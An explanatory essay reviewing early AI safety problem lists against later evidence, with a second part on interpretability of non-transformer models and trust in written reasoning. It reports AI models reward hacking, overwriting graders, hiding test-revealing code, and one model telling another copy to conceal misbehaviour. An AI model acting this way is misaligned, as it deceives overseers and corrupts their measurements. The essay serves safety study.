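The year before his Atari experiments, Paul Christiano and five co-authors published a list of safety problems. They suggested, among other things, training an agent on Atari games with only a few direct reward signals. Researchers at DeepMind published another list in 2017. Both groups mostly had game agents and robots in mind, so their lists can be used to test whether their choice of problems held up over about a decade. If the choices depended on the systems of the time, most of the problems should have lost their importance when researchers turned to language models.

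### Two lists from the time of game agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses how to prevent accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional supervision (scalable oversight). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or bring habits from the office to a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

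Amodei and colleagues mainly discussed reinforcement learning and supervised learning, but expected similar problems in other kinds of AI. They also noted that some of the problems they described only make sense for reinforcement learning.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight problems into small games on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. Four of the problems were already on the 2016 list: side effects, reward hacking (under the name "reward gaming"), safe exploration and distributional shift. The other four games tested whether an agent lets people interrupt it, behaves the same when its supervisor is absent, behaves well when it can modify itself, and can tell friendly from hostile intentions.

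In each game, the agent receives a reward, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. The side-effects game offers the same choice as the box puzzle in Turner's tests. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the game, reports that the quick route earns a reward of 45 and the detour 43. The hidden function subtracts 10 for the stuck box, so the quick route's performance score is only 35.

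In the off-switch game, the agent must cross a square that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends, while it loses a point per step. A button off the direct route disables the switch. An agent that ignores the button scores 42 if it gets across and about −100 if it doesn't, an average of about −29. An agent that presses the button scores 38 every time, so the visible reward favours disabling the off switch. The hidden function counts only episodes without an interruption, so it favours the direct route, which scores 42 in those episodes compared with 38 for pressing the button.

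Leike and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning agents on these games. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but scored badly on the hidden function where the two differed. The researchers expected this, because neither agent had any mechanism for handling the difference.

### A boat that never finished the race

The best-known example of reward hacking appeared six months after the 2016 list. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than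 human players.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who wrote the post, suggested fixing the problem by having the agent imitate human players or learn from human feedback. They also suggested training it on many similar games, from which it might pick up the common-sense idea that players are supposed to finish a race.

In *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged several scattered collections of such cases and invited readers to submit more. She included only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor. The collection had about 60 entries by 2020, when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues published *Specification gaming*. In one entry, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated robot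 was supposed to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as AI improved, because a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss. They also said they had no objective way to distinguish a loophole from a brilliant solution, such as the move that surprised human experts in AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol. A collection like this shows that reward hacking occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often, because nobody submits the cases in which an agent did what its designers wanted.

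### Models that know they are cheating

Language models gave researchers a better idea of how often reward hacking happens. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes cases from tests of how well models can do software and AI research tasks without help. In one task, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched for the right answer, which the scoring code had already calculated for comparison, and returned it. The program also switched off the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success.

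METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its task sets. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the models hacked RE-Bench more because they could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

These rates are probably too low. METR looked for suspicious runs by searching for surprisingly high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it used both methods on the same runs of an earlier model, both found two cases, transcript review alone found another two, and the score search alone found one. Some cases were hard to classify. On one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit might have come from successful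 cheating in training.

METR points out that the CoastRunners agent could not have known it was cheating, because it had no concept of boats or races. o3 seemed to know it was cheating on the graphics-chip task. METR showed it the plan for that task and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its hacks were acceptable.

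On one task METR tested, asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 reward-hacked in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt and 19 of 20 when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. A difference of three runs is too small to show that the request increased hacking. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs.

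This result counts against one of the remedies from 2016. Amodei and Clark hoped that an agent with common sense about games would finish the race, but o3 has a good deal of common sense about programming and still hacked its reward.

### One model with three time horizons

A year later, reward hacking made it hard to measure a model's ability. METR summarises ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests.

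When METR counted every attempt at cheating as a failure, as it usually does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the figure above 270 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no runs left. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

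No scoring rule can fix this, because nobody knows what Sol would have done without the shortcut. Counting a hack as a failure assumes Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits Sol with a solution it never produced. In 2016 reward hacking was mainly a risk in training robots. Now it also affects how researchers judge evidence, because they have to find any cheating before they can believe a score.

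METR drew some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Amodei and colleagues had thought of the same difficulty a decade earlier. They proposed leaving deliberate loopholes as "trip wires" to catch a reward-hacking agent, but warned that a capable one might see through them. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

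### Wrong goals from a correct reward

A designer can also reward exactly what she wants and still get an agent that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, the platform game that an earlier team had used for interpretability. The agent earned points, 10 of them, only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

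The agent collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident, so the coin still had some influence. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Nothing in training had settled whether colour or shape mattered, and a person who watched the agent succeed in training could not have told which it had learned. (Turner's cheese-seeking mouse came from another of this group's mazes.)

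Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's value estimate. It was highest next to the wall where the coin used to be, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place with the highest estimated value. Anyone who had used the estimate to infer the agent's goal would have been wrong.

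*CoinRun* (2023) reports an algorithm that learned to pursue the coin in the altered levels without new information about reward. However, it needed access to those levels to correct its behavior, since it did so by continuing to train on them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a model misgeneralises its goal if it could do the intended task in a new situation but competently does something else that would also have worked in training. The model need not represent a goal internally. In one of the paper's games, an agent collected apples and picked up shields to protect itself from monsters. It was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained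 on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake.

Two of their five examples were language models. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it worked out a sum after asking the user for two unknown numbers. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The other model, InstructGPT, gave informative answers even when they were harmful. Both examples are weaker than CoinRun, because Gopher may simply have continued the pattern of its ten samples, and InstructGPT's reward was at fault if labellers sometimes rewarded harmful but informative answers.

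Reward hacking provides more recent evidence. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so it had presumably learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on harmless reward hacks went on to find new ones and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. This is stronger evidence than Gopher's odd question because the models pursued high scores competently on hard tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues knew that their reward was correct, but a model that learned to cheat in training must have had a reward that it could cheat.

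### The case that these worries belonged to game agents

For some years, language models seemed to make much of this obsolete. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay from the time of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this case well in response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had imagined a programmer who gives an AI a formal criterion of success, which the AI then satisfies in some disastrous way. The essay replies that people now describe the program they want in ordinary language, and the model has a knack for "doing what you mean". On this view, Bostrom's picture was a relic of a time when people could hardly imagine general intelligence except as a system that maximises a formal goal.

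The author accepted that models might have hidden goals or learn to seize control of their own reward, but thought that anyone who had estimated the risk when maximisers were the only model available should lower that estimate. Turner similarly remarked that a robot run by a language model would hardly smash a vase by taking an instruction too literally.

Both were right that language models would understand what people want. METR's findings also don't contradict Turner's remark, because o3 did not misread its instructions. The findings do undermine the inference that a model will carry out a request as the user meant if it understands the request. However, METR detected no cheating in more than 99% of o3's runs on HCAST, and cheating was most common where the model could see the scoring function, which is close to the formal criterion Bostrom described. The essay may still be mostly right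 about everyday requests with no score attached.

The main change in the meantime was in training. GPT-3 learned to predict text and had no reward to hack. Developers then trained models on human ratings, where they found the milder problem of over-optimisation. Later they used reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers to produce reasoning models such as o3. Researchers have since found that this last kind of training makes models exploit flawed tasks substantially more often. So the worry came from training on rewards, which game agents and reasoning models share, rather than from games or a particular architecture. Amodei and colleagues had already tied some of the problems they described to reinforcement learning. A researcher who gave up on reward hacking after studying GPT-3 would have judged that model correctly but missed the problem in its successors.

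### What became of the nine problems

The lists contain nine different problems between them, and these have fared very differently with language models.

| Problem | List | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | both | central |
| Scalable oversight | 2016 | central |
| Absent supervisor | 2017 | central |
| Side effects | both | changed in form |
| Interruptibility | 2017 | changed in form |
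| Distributional shift | both | changed in form |
| Adversaries | 2017 | changed in form |
| Safe exploration | both | little studied |
| Self-modification | 2017 | little studied |

Scalable oversight became the subject of work on human feedback and debate. Evidence on most of the other problems comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which tested four language models on text versions of the 2017 games. The prompts showed the grid and the available moves but did not mention the goal, the rewards or safety.

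In the absent supervisor game, one square carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the short route across it whether or not the supervisor was there, which is careless but isn't the deceit the game was meant to catch. As a result, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The evidence that the absent supervisor problem is central comes from elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents that included a model instructing another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

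**Side effects.** The hidden penalty for a stuck box is at most 10 points, and the average gap between the two scores ranged from 6.4 to 9.5 across the four models. The models must therefore have left the box stuck in most episodes. Çağatan and Zhao do not emphasize this gap, and a model that was told nothing about boxes has little reason to protect one. The problem has changed form because language models act on files and software more than on objects such as vases, so *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds office versions of five of the games, with tasks such as moving a database and deploying software.

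**Interruptibility.** Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model, scored 41.3 on the hidden function, about the maximum. A game agent with this score would have learned to leave the button alone, but Qwen's score came from a misunderstanding. It mistook the interruption square for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the object up. The researchers discovered this only by reading the model's reasoning. Researchers now also study shutdown with written scenarios, which leave less room for this kind of mistake.

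**Distributional shift.** When the layout of a lava field changed, all four models scored below zero on average, out of a possible score of about 40. GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but sometimes misjudged its position, which is an ordinary failure of competence. CoinRun shows a more worrying failure, in which the agent keeps its skill after the change but no longer pursues the intended goal. Neither list describes this failure clearly.

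**Adversaries.** The best model scored 38.4 out of about 40 at telling friends from adversaries on the grid. With language models, the adversary is more often a person who writes a malicious prompt, and a grid cannot represent that.

All four models nearly solved the safe exploration and self-modification games. These problems look less pressing in their original form, because a model that has read about lava can know it is dangerous without stepping in it. The problems could return as agents learn by acting on real computers, where what they have read may not cover every mistake.

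The results for reward hacking are less clear than the title of Çağatan and Zhao's paper suggests. In their version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares instead of completing laps, and continued after noticing the pattern. But it earned only 9.4 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps, so GPT-5-mini's behavior looks more like getting stuck than reward hacking. The training experiments are better evidence of reward hacking, because the gap between visible and hidden scores widened when smaller models were trained directly on the visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao think these models were competent enough to settle into a rewarding habit before they came across the safe one.

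### Judgement or breadth

Seven of the nine problems still matter in some form, which seems a good record for lists written with robots and game agents in mind. They lasted partly because they were broad. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by whether the objective was wrong, impractical to check often, or correct but badly learned. Almost any failure of a learning system fits one of these descriptions, so later systems were bound to produce examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five definitions to real cases and looked for aspects of each case that such frameworks neglect.

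The lists still left out some problems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the 2016 list with a later one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which adds monitoring AI systems and the safety of the wider setting in which people use them. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability and scalable oversight because they found these hard to express as a grid, so the kind of experiment available limited which problems they chose.

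Some of the 2016 claims were also specific enough that later systems could have proved them false. Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They argued that an agent with a broad range of actions could tamper with whatever computes its reward, which is close to what o3 did when it replaced its grader. They also warned of feedback loops, such as a system that makes popular advertisements more popular by showing them in larger type. MIRI describes a similar loop at OpenAI, where a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI included those models' answers in the training data for new models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

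They were less successful with experiments and remedies. They suggested testing agents in obstacle courses full of vases and in simulated worlds where an agent could distort its own perception. Penalties for changing the environment, which Turner later developed, have had little influence on language models. They also thought systems that only make recommendations had fairly limited potential for harm, but language models began as roughly that kind of system.

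The lists may also deserve less credit for foresight because Amodei, Olah and Christiano went on to lead much of the research on language models. The field may have studied these problems partly because the same people were choosing what to study. That could explain why scalable oversight became a large research area, but not why o3 replaced its grader, since METR had designed its tasks to prevent cheating and OpenAI had no reason to want a model that cheats. The researchers of 2016 seem to have judged well, at least on reward hacking.

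## Tests on models that are not standard language transformers

Some interpretability researchers have tried to prepare for the next change of architecture by applying techniques from language transformers to other kinds of network. Nobody knows whether any of these networks will replace the transformer, but the attempts give an early indication of what a researcher could still use if one did.

These tests also separate some of the factors that changed together when Olah moved from image classifiers to language models. Mamba has no attention heads but, like a language transformer, predicts the next token in ordinary text, so it differs mainly in architecture. An image transformer has nearly the same architecture as a language transformer but different data and a different task.

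### Language models without attention

When a transformer processes a token, its attention heads can draw on every earlier token. A recurrent network has only a summary of fixed size, called its state, which it updates at each token. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that perform about as well as transformers of the same size. Each number h in Mamba's state changes by the rule

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,

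where xₜ is the input at token t. Aₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, and Bₜ both depend on the current token. Suppose h is 4. At an unimportant word, A might be 0.9 and Bx might be 0, so h only falls to 3.6. At a name, A might be 0.1 and Bx might be 5, so h becomes 5.4 and holds mostly new information. Before this update, a short convolution mixes each token's numbers with those of the tokens just before it.

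In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three techniques on recurrent networks. For steering, they used the subtraction from Turner's team, averaged over many pairs of examples. They expected this to work without changes, and it did. They also expected the compressed state of recurrent networks to make them easier to steer than transformers, but the results did not show this. In two models of about three billion parameters trained on the same text, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. Steering the state directly also worked, but combining it with ordinary steering added little.

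Another technique, the tuned lens, trains a simple map for each layer that turns the model's intermediate state into a prediction of the next token. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that it should transfer to Mamba and RWKV because it needs only layers that add their output to a running total, which both have. The predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers the lens returned the input tokens, because Mamba uses the same embedding table for input and output. A 2016 experiment on image classifiers partly inspired the lens, so the idea had already survived one change of architecture.

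The last test used models that the team had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained on easy questions without the name could recover the right answers to hard questions that included it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one simple probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on a comparable transformer. A method for flagging the Bob questions as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba (0.82 against 0.85). Paulo and colleagues concluded that the techniques largely work "out-of-the-box", but they did not test techniques that explain how a model computes its answer.

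### Facts and names in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used activation patching to find which activations matter when Mamba recalls a fact. They ran Mamba on a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan played, and again with Pelé in his place. They then copied one activation from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how far the probability of "basketball" returned to its value in the Jordan run. If that probability is 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 after the copy, the activation restores half the difference. Across 400 facts, the important activations were in the early and middle layers at the last token of the person's name, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in transformers.

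ROME edits a fact in a transformer by slightly changing the weights of one MLP layer. Mamba has no MLP layers, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing three different weight matrices. One controls a gate that resembles an MLP layer in some ways, since it matters mostly at the end of the subject's name and does not feed into the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Edits to the gate often succeeded but became unreliable in some middle layers. Edits to the layer's output matrix worked best, although a researcher relying on the resemblance to an MLP layer would have picked the gate.

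One technique for studying transformers transferred only partly to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can stop an attention head from passing information between two particular tokens. Mamba's convolution and state mix tokens together, so Sharma and colleagues could only hide a token from all later tokens at once, by replacing its contribution with an average. The flow of information still looked similar to that in transformers, but this less precise test could not show whether the last token has the same special role in Mamba as it does in transformers.

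Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern comes from the task. A model that reads from beginning to end can recognise a name only when it reaches the name's last part, so that is a natural place to recall facts about the person. They expect future models that read in this order to behave similarly. Their argument does not apply to models that do not read in order.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tried the harder task of finding a circuit. They used ACDC, a tool Garriga-Alonso had helped develop that finds circuits automatically. They gave a small Mamba model sentences such as "Ann, Ben and Cal went to the shop. Ann and Cal gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Ben". In transformers, "name mover" heads attend from the final "to" to the correct name and copy it (*Neuroplasticity and Corruption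 in Model Mechanisms*, 2025), but Mamba has no such heads.

Several experiments pointed to layer 39 of the model's 48. In one, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from moving the relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until the model answered correctly about 90% of the time. Layer 39 was always the first they restored. They also found that subtracting one name's average activation at this layer and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time. Swaps worked well among the three names in the first sentence, but less well between those names and the repeated names in the second.

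They had to adapt another automatic tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers matters. The tool normally adds up its estimates over the whole text, but they kept a separate estimate for each position. They still do not know what the layers before 39 contribute, how later layers decode the answer, or why layer 39 shifts each name one position forward.

These studies show that many techniques transfer to a new architecture, but they only suggest that the judgement behind them transfers too. Each team began with a behaviour that other researchers had already explained in transformers, so nobody had to decide what was worth explaining in Mamba. If Mamba does something important that transformers don't, this approach would probably miss it.

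The evidence about judging results is slightly better. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso set aside sentences with only two names because the task was too easy and the results were misleading. When a plot suggested that names had moved by one position, they noted that it could not establish a cause, and they intervened on the convolution to find which layer was responsible. Both precautions transferred easily because they would also have been sensible on a transformer.

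### Image transformers

*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda) introduces a software library that brings standard language techniques to image transformers. Sonia Joseph, who wrote the article, compares working on vision to doing language interpretability "in a fun-house mirror". An image transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats them much like tokens, but each patch can draw on every other patch, rather than only on earlier ones. Joseph points out that this makes it unclear which way information flows and what an induction head would be. Images also lack a standard vocabulary, so a yellow patch on a goldfinch could count as "yellow", "wing" or "bird".

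Some techniques still worked. Joseph applied the network's final classifier to each patch separately, although the network had learned only to give each picture a single label. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labeled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet. For another picture, she changed the network's answer from tabby cat to Border collie by altering the output of one attention head. These were preliminary demonstrations on a few images.

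A commenter doubted that interpretability researchers urgently needed to branch out to other kinds of data. The commenter thought the field had not yet done anything useful with any of them, language included, and saw little reason to think a method could solve the problem for language but not for images. The commenter compared the worry to complaining that fusion power research covers only plants in the United States, when the real difficulty is building one that works.

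Another commenter suggested that studying image models might break researchers' habit of starting from familiar concepts. Researchers looked for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, for example, because grammar already has a name for them. A language model may rely on many useful categories that nobody has named, and researchers who always start from familiar concepts will overlook them. People have fewer ready-made concepts for the contents of an image. If the commenter is right, changing systems could improve a researcher's choice of problem.

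*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, provides a test of the view that methods need no separate development for each architecture. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in three image transformers, then looked for circuits that link the features. They measured how much of the network's score for a class remained when they kept only the circuit, averaging over circuits of different sizes. In a standard image transformer, the method taken from language models preserved 64.9% of the score, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. Selecting features by their links to those already in the circuit raised this to 74.2%. Correcting the gradients, which are known to be noisy in image transformers, raised it to 94.1%.

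The commenter was therefore right that the basic method would transfer. But a researcher who stopped at 64.9% might have blamed the features when the fault was in the gradients, and she would not have known to check the gradients from experience with language models alone.

Kim and colleagues also found curve detectors in the second layer of the standard image transformer. So Olah's universality claim held for one of his best-known examples when the architecture changed from convolution to attention.

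### A network that plans in Sokoban

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) returned to game-playing agents. It studied a convolutional recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to push boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible. The researchers, who also included Garriga-Alonso, wanted to know how a network represents plans and goals, because a network that plans could be planning for the wrong goal. That concern comes from work on goal misgeneralisation and does not depend on the architecture.

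A research team trained linear probes to predict, from the network's hidden state, which way a box would move from each square. The probes correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. To test whether the network used this information, the team changed the hidden state just enough to alter the probe's prediction. The box then moved in the new direction 49% of the time, or 82% if the team counted success in any direction that did not leave the box obviously stuck.

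A probe for the player's own movements had an F1 score of 0.72, not far below the box probe's 0.86, but changing what it detected altered the player's move only 7% of the time. Information can be easy to read in a network and still have little effect on what the network does. Researchers who use probes on language models also have to check whether changing what a probe detects changes the model's behavior.

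The network also sometimes moves in a circle before it touches any box, although it loses points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that circling gives it more time to compute. The plan they could read from the hidden state improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they gave the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

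Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Certain channels of the hidden state store the plan. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. The filters between channels extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values mark obstacles. The team could read this from small convolutional filters, much as Olah and colleagues had read the curve circuit, so a skill of little use on language transformers became useful again.

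The team also changed its view of what it had found. In 2024 it reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search, meaning that it did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. In slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the same kind of network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself optimises for some goal. The new evidence was that channels for different directions suppress one another until one wins, which the slides describe as "sort of a value function". It is debatable whether that counts as comparing plans. The techniques had worked well by then, but they could not settle how much competition between plans amounts to optimisation.

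### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again, and repeats. Joseph expected diffusion models to require a larger conceptual leap than image transformers, largely because of these repeated steps.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, applied sparse autoencoders to two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They say the transfer was not "plug-and-play". Their two main changes came from the masking and repetition that Joseph had in mind. They had to choose whether to train an autoencoder on masked or visible positions, and they tried each. For steering, they had to choose whether to add a feature's direction at every position or only at those still masked, and they added it again at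 every denoising step. These changes look smaller than Joseph expected, at least for this technique.

Steering worked well, especially in late layers. On a score that rewards both the intended concept and fluent text, the best version for Dream reached 0.38 at the deepest layer tested, while Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, scored −0.02. At a middle layer, Qwen was slightly ahead, 0.14 to 0.11. Wang and colleagues matched the text length and the range of steering strengths, but a method that intervenes at each of 30 steps has more chances to work. Steering ordinary models with autoencoders is also a weak baseline, because it did much worse than prompting on AxBench.

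A familiar measure can also mean something different on a new architecture. When researchers replace an ordinary model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, its predictions usually get worse, and they treat the damage as a sign of what the autoencoder missed. In Dream's early layers, the replacement sometimes made predictions better. Wang and colleagues present this as a point in the autoencoders' favour. But a perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged, so an improvement also means that the reconstruction differs from the original in a way that affects predictions. A researcher who had learned on ordinary models that less damage is better would probably miss this.

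Wang and colleagues also rely on automated interpretability scores. Given what Heap and colleagues found with transformers that had random weights, these scores would be more informative if compared with those for a diffusion model with random weights.

### Trust in written reasoning

A change of architecture could also undermine researchers' everyday judgements about how far to trust what a model writes before it answers. METR used transcripts to catch some of o3's reward hacking, and Çağatan and Zhao used them to spot Qwen's misunderstanding in the off-switch game.

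The structure of a standard transformer is a reason to give such text some weight. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and the last layer's output can reach the first layer again only through the token that the model writes. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass through the layers therefore has to go partly through the text, where a person can read it. The written reasoning may still be dishonest or incomplete, because a model can do shorter calculations without writing them out and can use words in unusual ways.

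This constraint does not apply to a model that reasons in hidden states, because it feeds its activations back into itself without turning them into words. In the Sokoban network, a small example, the output of the last layer returns to the first layer as numbers, and an observer sees only a player walking in circles. The researchers needed probes to find the plan, and then interventions to learn which probes were reliable. A language model built this way might still write a fluent explanation beside its answer. Although the main reason for trusting that explanation would be gone, an experienced reader of transcripts could find it as convincing as before.

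Some diffusion language models fill in their highest-confidence positions first, wherever those are in the text, so the conclusion could be in place before the steps that seem to lead to it. A reader used to ordinary models would naturally assume that the model computed the text in the order it appears on the page.

Written reasoning can also become less trustworthy without a change of architecture. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, but it is not known whether the architecture contributed. Training alone can change what a model's outputs reveal. Ethan Perez, for example, stopped trusting models' probabilities to be calibrated after the models were trained on human feedback. Researchers who recheck their trust in transcripts only when the architecture changes may therefore do so too late.

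## What studies of experts and of scientists who change field show

Someone who keeps trusting a model's written reasoning after the model has changed is like any expert whose subject has changed. The cases so far involve a handful of researchers, and much of the evidence about their judgement comes from the researchers themselves. Psychologists have tested experts on altered versions of familiar tasks, and economists have followed large numbers of scientists who changed topic. Few of these people worked on AI, so the findings apply to AI safety only to the extent that the changes they faced resemble a change of model architecture.

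### Chess players, bridge players and accountants

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed far more pieces correctly than the others when the position came from a real game, but his advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. He evidently relied on recognising familiar groups of pieces, which are rare on a random board, rather than on a better memory in general.

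The chess experiment tested only memory, which is one part of playing well, but it shows that a skill can look general and still depend on familiar patterns. Olah had similar trouble with the MLP neurons of language models. Moving to transformers removed less of the familiar structure than randomizing a chess board does, though, and his experience still helped with some attention heads.

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) changed the rules of bridge and found that experts had more trouble adapting than novices, as *Expertise as mental set* recounts. They also found that deep changes hurt experts more than superficial ones did. Renaming the suits is a superficial change, because players can translate the names and carry on. A deep change, such as changing who leads to the next trick, disrupts players' plans, and novices have fewer plans to disrupt.

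*Expertise as mental set* also describes an experiment by Marchant and colleagues (1991) on a new tax rule that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly, even though they had just read it. This weakens the argument that taste will survive because a researcher can read up on a new architecture. She may know a fact about transformers and still reason as if she were studying an image classifier.

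A study of chess problems by Bilalic and colleagues (2008) is more hopeful. It examined the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better but less familiar one. Even experts showed the effect, but it was weaker in stronger players. However, the rules of chess stayed the same, and only the best move was unusual. A new architecture is probably more like the altered bridge game, where the experts' knowledge was partly wrong.

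Whether a new architecture is a deep change depends on what the researcher does. Someone who studies reward hacking can move from a boat race to a programming task and find much the same situation, with a score and an unintended way to raise it, so mostly the names change. Someone who explains networks by reading their weights finds that the units and the possible experiments are different. In the tests on Mamba, steering worked unaltered, but the search for a circuit needed adapted tools.

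Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the successful intuitions of people such as firefighters. They tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had long practice in it with good feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust.

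A change of architecture can remove both conditions, because some of the old regularities no longer hold and researchers have barely begun to practise on the new system. More practice will restore a researcher's judgement if the new system has regularities of its own, and practitioners who advise getting faster feedback assume that it does. Practice is less certain to restore her judgement about which problems to choose, since a question's importance may depend on events that follow no stable pattern.

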